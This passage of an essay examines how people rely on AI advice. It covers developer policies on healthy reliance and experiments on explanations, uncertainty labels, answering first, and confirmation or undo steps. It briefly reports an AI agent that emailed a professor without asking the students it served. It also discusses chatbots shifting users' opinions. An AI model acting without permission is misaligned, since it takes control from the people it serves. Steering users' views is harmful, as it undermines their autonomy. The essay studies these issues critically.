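A lack of regret can be just as misleading, because if the chatbot persuaded the teacher that she owes her father nothing, she may never feel that anything went wrong. Asking her whether she endorses the move on reflection would not help much, because she would be reflecting with the opinion the chatbot gave her. Dworkin's account of autonomy deals with this by requiring that the reflection not be shaped by manipulation or deception, but a researcher then has to find out what shaped it. The influence need not be dramatic. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Jakesch and others in which writing with an opinionated language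 model shifted the opinions people expressed in their texts.

Endorsement is still the better test, provided the person knows how she came to her decision. If the teacher rereads the conversation, notices that the chatbot mentioned her salary eleven times and her father once, and still thinks she chose well, that is fairly strong evidence that the choice was hers.

### What developers say about reliance

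Anthropic has adopted a version of this test for its own models. In *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can just provide it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. Claude may also give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about her having other support.

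Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on itself. They reason that Claude, unlike a human adviser, talks to a very large number of people at once, so a slight push towards its own opinions could make a whole society's views more alike. Much like defenders of well-placed trust, they consider it healthy to depend on a source one cannot check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as the source is reliable and people's trust in it would change if it weren't.

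The rule is sensible, but Claude has to apply it during a conversation, before the person has reflected. It would have to guess whether the teacher will later be glad of a firm recommendation. Askell and colleagues also warn against paternalism, and it would be hard to reconcile that warning with a chatbot that refused to answer her until she had examined her feelings about her father.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced the current version of its own rules on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves, and the company added a default on doing so. Taken literally, this is a stricter requirement than Anthropic's, since a person can endorse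 a form of reliance that leaves her no more able than before. But OpenAI treats faithfulness to people's intentions as the foundation of its approach, so it presumably doesn't want its models to give a coding lesson to someone who only wants the code.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. The teacher's question is a hard case because two things she could reasonably want, a straight answer and a decision of her own, conflict.

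Both companies describe goals that neither claims to have achieved. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new rules and that it is exploring new training methods. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied date from the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they cannot show whether it works.

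### Asking the users

Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and following them over several conversations. Researchers could recruit people who are about to make a personal decision, such as whether to move or to end a relationship, and ask them beforehand what matters most to them and how much they trust the chatbot. Half of them, chosen at random, would talk the decision over with the chatbot, and the other half would decide without it.

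Three months later, interviewers who did not know which group each person was in would ask whether the decision fitted what she cared about and whether it had seemed right before she knew the outcome. Answers from the group without the chatbot would show how often people regret such decisions when they don't use one. The people who had used the chatbot would then reread their conversations and say whether they still approved of how they had decided.

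This would help explain the thumbs up. If many people who had approved of a conversation at the time were unhappy when they reread it, their initial approval would be misleading. If they were still glad to have left the decision to the AI, their desire to defer would be real, and developers would have less reason to discourage it. Because the researchers had asked about trust beforehand, they could also see whether more trusting people moved further from their original priorities.

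Moving away from those priorities would not always mean losing autonomy. The teacher might say at the start that her career comes first, then realise while talking to the chatbot that she cannot bear to leave her father. The interviewers would have to ask her what changed her mind, and she might not know whether the chatbot had helped her discover what she cared about or had persuaded her to change her priorities.

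## Whether design can reduce misplaced reliance

Designers have tried to keep people from accepting bad output by adding explanations, showing confidence estimates, making people answer before they see the system's answer, and asking them to confirm its actions. Most experiments on these features score people against known right answers, so they measure reliance and accuracy but provide little direct evidence about autonomy.

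### Trading one error for another

Suppose an archivist is sorting street photographs by whether they were taken before 1914. Software suggests an answer for each, and she has been accepting too many wrong ones, so her manager puts a banner above every photograph saying "This system makes mistakes." This is true, but the banner appears with good and bad suggestions alike, so if it lowers her trust, she will probably reject more of both. Praise for the software's record would have the opposite effect.

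In an experiment reported in *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, however well it performed, and one that only recommended an answer did the reverse. An AI that acted as an analyst reduced both errors, but only when its performance was low.

The aim is therefore appropriate reliance, which for the archivist means accepting good suggestions and rejecting bad ones. This is not always possible, because random errors have no pattern for people to detect, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. If all of a system's errors are random, people do best by always following it when it is more accurate than they are and never following it when it is less accurate. The archivist can improve on that only if the software errs in ways she could notice, such as misdating shops that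 kept their old signs.

### Two rates of reliance

Schemmer and colleagues also introduced two rates that many researchers now use. Participants commit to an answer, see the AI's answer, and then decide.

relative AI reliance = times they switched to the AI's right answer ÷ times they were wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times they kept their right answer ÷ times they were right and the AI was wrong

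The rates leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. Suppose the archivist and the software disagree about 60 photographs, and the software is right about 40 of them. Here is how she does without the banner and with it:

| | Without the banner | With the banner |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the software is right (40 cases) | 28 (70%) | 22 (55%) |
| Keeps her answer when she is right (20 cases) | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |
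| Over-reliance errors | 8 | 4 |
| Under-reliance errors | 12 | 18 |
| Correct decisions | 40 | 38 |

The banner halves her over-reliance, but she gets fewer photographs right. She has become a little more selective, since she accepts half as many wrong suggestions and only about a fifth fewer right ones. Her accuracy falls because the software is right in twice as many of the disagreements as she is. Her rate of accepting right suggestions falls by 15 percentage points, so her rate of rejecting wrong ones would have to rise by 30 points to make up for it, and it rises by 20. If she had been right in 40 of the disagreements and the software in 20, the same changes in the rates would have raised her score from 38 to 43.

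*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to tell which cases to follow it in. The banner increases the first loss and reduces the second. It could still be worth having, because a count of correct decisions treats over-reliance and under-reliance as equally bad. With the banner, the archivist makes four fewer over-reliance errors and six more under-reliance errors, so it helps her overall if accepting a wrong date is more than 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

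Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues warn in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025) against judging a design by accuracy or reliance alone. If an AI is right in seven cases out of ten and a person follows seven of its recommendations, she can get from four to ten right, depending on which seven she follows. A design can also raise accuracy just by making people follow a good system more often. In the example, the archivist would get 40 right by accepting every suggestion, the same number she gets by using her judgement without the banner.

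### A count of the experiments

Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies of AI advice that measured appropriate reliance by people's behavior. Ten used what they call the traditional view, which counts every acceptance of a wrong recommendation as over-reliance, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. Shaw and Nave's figure for people who followed wrong answers has this weakness. Another ten used the two rates. The remaining two used a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the AI's influence made decisions better or worse.

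Interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Among the harmful influences, Raees and Papangelis list task difficulty, a poor first impression of the AI and people's knowledge of the subject, which are mostly circumstances a designer has to work with rather than design choices. The helpful interventions include second opinions and several ways of making people think harder. Displays of the AI's uncertainty and two common types of explanation had no clear effect. Twenty of the studies used novices and seven simulated the AI, so the count is a poor guide to how experts would behave with a real system.

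### Explanations

An explanation can help the archivist if it gives her something to check. If the software dates a photograph by a car's headlamps, she can look at the headlamps. If it lists "vehicles, clothing, street lighting", she learns what it took into account but has no better idea whether the date is right.

In some of the early experiments that Schemmer and colleagues reviewed, explanations improved people's use of advice, but in others they led people to accept more bad advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people whose explanations included examples switched to right advice more often than people whose explanations only listed features, but kept their own right answers less often than people who got no explanation. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises later research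 as showing that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance and can increase it.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they rejected was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, but only because people followed the AI more and the AI was usually right. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% its members would have reached by always following the AI.

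Explanations may work better when they make checking easier. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which easily digestible explanations reduced over-reliance. This fits the rule that a check is worth making when the effort it takes is smaller than the harm it is likely to prevent. Access to evidence may matter more than access to the AI's reasoning. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence less.

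An explanation supports the archivist's independent judgement if she can test it. If it only persuades her, she may become more accurate when the software is good, but she still depends on it as much as before. The experiment with used cars measured reliance and accuracy, and its results seem to fit persuasion better than testing.

### Stated uncertainty

Suppose the software labels 80 of 100 photographs "confident" and 20 "unsure". It gets 95% of the first group right and half of the second, so it makes four errors among the 80 and ten among the 20. Unlike the banner, the labels show the archivist which photographs to check. If she looks closely at just the 20 "unsure" ones, she examines ten of the software's 14 errors.

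This works only if the labels match the software's actual errors and she can date the doubtful photographs better than the software can. The cases that confuse a system are often hard for people too. The evidence is as mixed as it is for explanations. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies in which information about an AI's confidence or reasoning helped people calibrate their trust, and others in which it increased over-reliance.

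People also take agreement between an AI's assessments as a sign of certainty when it isn't one. The AI in the car experiment assessed each car once from its photographs and once from its specifications, then combined the two. Some participants saw both assessments. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments agreed, participants who saw them followed more of the right advice than those who didn't (80.0% against 70.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (25.0% against 37.5%). When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference. Both assessments came from the same model, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

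Accurate labels would give people some added autonomy even if they didn't make decisions more accurate. The archivist could leave the 80 confident cases to the software and keep the 20 doubtful ones, knowing roughly what she was delegating. None of these experiments tested whether people use uncertainty this way.

### Answering first

People who have to answer before they see the AI's answer at least form a view of their own. This requirement is an example of a cognitive forcing function, the researchers' term for a feature that interrupts people to make them think. The best-known early test was a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, summarised in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025). The features tested were making people answer first, making them wait for the AI's answer, and letting them decide whether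 to see it. These features reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best.

Later results are less encouraging. Spillner and colleagues asked people to imagine working in a university's student support office. The 298 who finished the study read 15 students' records and decided who was on course to graduate and who might drop out. About half saw an AI's prediction alongside each record, and the others had to answer before they saw it. The AI was wrong about four of the students.

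The researchers report "no evidence" that the two-step workflow reduces over-reliance. In fact, people who answered first accepted significantly more of the wrong predictions, with odds about 1.6 times as high. For example, if people who saw the prediction immediately accepted half of the wrong ones, people who answered first would accept about 61%. They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8.

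Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. Another possibility is that some people first made the same mistake as the AI, took its agreement as confirmation and stopped thinking. Counting how many of the extra errors came from people who switched from their first answer could help to settle this. The experiment also included only four wrong predictions, and the stakes were imaginary. Designers can no longer assume that answering first helps, although the experiment does not prove that it generally backfires.

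Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing questions on 214 people who were reviewing an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify a plan's hidden assumptions, some had to answer "what if" questions about changing a step, some did both, and a control group did neither. The assumptions group over-relied least, but the difference was significant only against the "what if" group, not the control group. In a second analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the AI's work accurately than the control group. The paper's conclusion that these questions reduce over-reliance therefore needs better support.

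Writing tasks create a further problem because people can keep both their own text and the AI's. Ashktorab and colleagues had 34 people use an AI to write answers to questions about a company's benefits and policies. Many who had already written a correct answer added the AI's text to the end, even when the two conflicted. Forcing features improved the overall quality of the text but did not significantly reduce the harm done by the AI's false statements.

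Answering first could still protect parts of autonomy that these studies did not measure. The archivist would keep practising, which may matter if she has to work without the software, and she would know when she was changing her mind. In the student support experiment, people kept their first answer in about two-thirds of disagreements, so they usually did not simply hand over the decision.

### Confirmation and undo

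A confirmation step lets a person stop an action before it happens, and an undo button lets them reverse it afterwards. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared the two in a prototype that recognises a medicine and records that someone has taken it. Participants tried each version with empty or placebo containers.

| | Confirm first | Automatic, with undo | Fully automatic |
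|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and control (1 to 5, 27 people) | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Trust and reliance (1 to 5, 27 people) | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Ranked first (32 people) | 12 | 17 | 3 |

These ratings are valuable because few studies of design include questions about autonomy, but they are partly circular. The autonomy questions covered whether people could confirm decisions in advance and whether they could easily undo the system's actions. The fully automatic version offered neither for routine use, so it was bound to score badly on those questions. The rankings are better evidence that most participants wanted some control.

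Five of the 11 older adults whom You and Zhou interviewed preferred the fully automatic version. Some had poor memories or trembling hands, or found small buttons difficult, so each confirmation was extra work. Several still wanted to approve unusual or risky steps, such as a change of prescription. For actions with serious consequences, the researchers recommend an undo option if the action is routine and explicit confirmation if it is rare.

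That seems sensible as long as the action is reversible. Once someone has taken a pill, undo can correct only the record. Undo would also have done little for the students whose AI agent emailed a professor without asking them, unless the agent had waited before sending.

Both features keep people in control, but they prevent mistakes only if people notice them. A tired person may press "confirm" without checking, just as she might have let the system act. You and Zhou relied mainly on questionnaires and interviews and did not test whether any version helped people catch errors.

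Giving people ways to correct a system can also distort their trust in it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people who corrected the boxes a system had drawn around objects in pictures trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than people who did not correct them. Its real accuracy was the same for everyone. The effect disappeared in a more subjective task, where people adjusted a list of words that indicated a text's topic. Honeycutt and colleagues measured trust and perceived accuracy, so it is unclear whether people would also have relied on the system less.

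### Compulsory checks and the freedom to delegate

The archivist may know the software's weaknesses and still want it to date a box of postcards so she can spend the afternoon on a donor's family album. If the software makes her date every postcard first, it overrides a reasonable decision about her own work. Defenders of well-placed trust should count this as a loss of autonomy, even if the postcards are dated more accurately.

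People who hand over everything to an automated system may not feel free. Ghosh and colleagues cite research by Swaroop and others in which people who over-relied on AI put in less effort and felt they had less agency and choice. Over-relying may have caused those feelings, or people who already felt powerless may have stopped trying. A compulsory check would help only if over-relying was the cause.

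Whether it is reasonable to require checks also depends on who would suffer from a mistake. If a support officer wrongly accepts that a student is doing well, the student goes without help. The university can reasonably make the officer check to protect the student, but this still reduces the officer's freedom to delegate. The case for requiring checks is much weaker when someone uses AI for her own affairs. Paying people for right answers and telling them how they did, which helped in Shaw and Nave's experiments, leaves them free to decide what to check.

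Another solution is to let people impose the check on themselves. The archivist could have the system withhold its answer on portraits until she has given her own, because she wants to stay good at dating them, and turn this requirement off for postcards. She would then be restricting herself for her own reasons. The setting would need to be easy to change, since people who choose a level of automation tend to stay with it.

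None of this addresses the fourth part of autonomy, acting on one's own values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes that personal advice may have no single correct answer, so nobody can calculate the two rates for the teacher deciding whether to move away from her father. Writing down her priorities before asking for advice might help her notice if the conversation changed them, but experiments that score right answers cannot test that.

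### Trials in real workplaces

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers on ways to match trust to a system's abilities and found no field studies among them. An archivist who sees a confirmation box 200 times a day might stop reading it within a week, which a 15-minute experiment would probably not detect.

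A group of archives could randomly assign staff to six months with no forced check, a compulsory first answer, or a first answer they could switch off. Measuring the two rates would be awkward because researchers need a first answer to calculate them, and asking for one is the intervention they want to test. They could instead hide the software's suggestion for a small random share of photographs in every group, and mix in photographs whose dates they knew. They could then compare how accurate each group was without a suggestion, with a right one and with a wrong one.

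If the compulsory check reduced errors in the first month but not in the sixth, its benefit would have come from novelty. If it never reduced errors, but staff who used it stayed better than others at dating photographs without the system, an archive might still keep it because it protects their skill.

The group that could switch off the check would show how much people value the freedom to delegate. If they left it on for portraits and turned it off for postcards, with no loss of accuracy, making the check compulsory would restrict them needlessly. If they turned it off everywhere and accepted more wrong dates, the archive would have to decide how many misdated photographs to tolerate to preserve that freedom.
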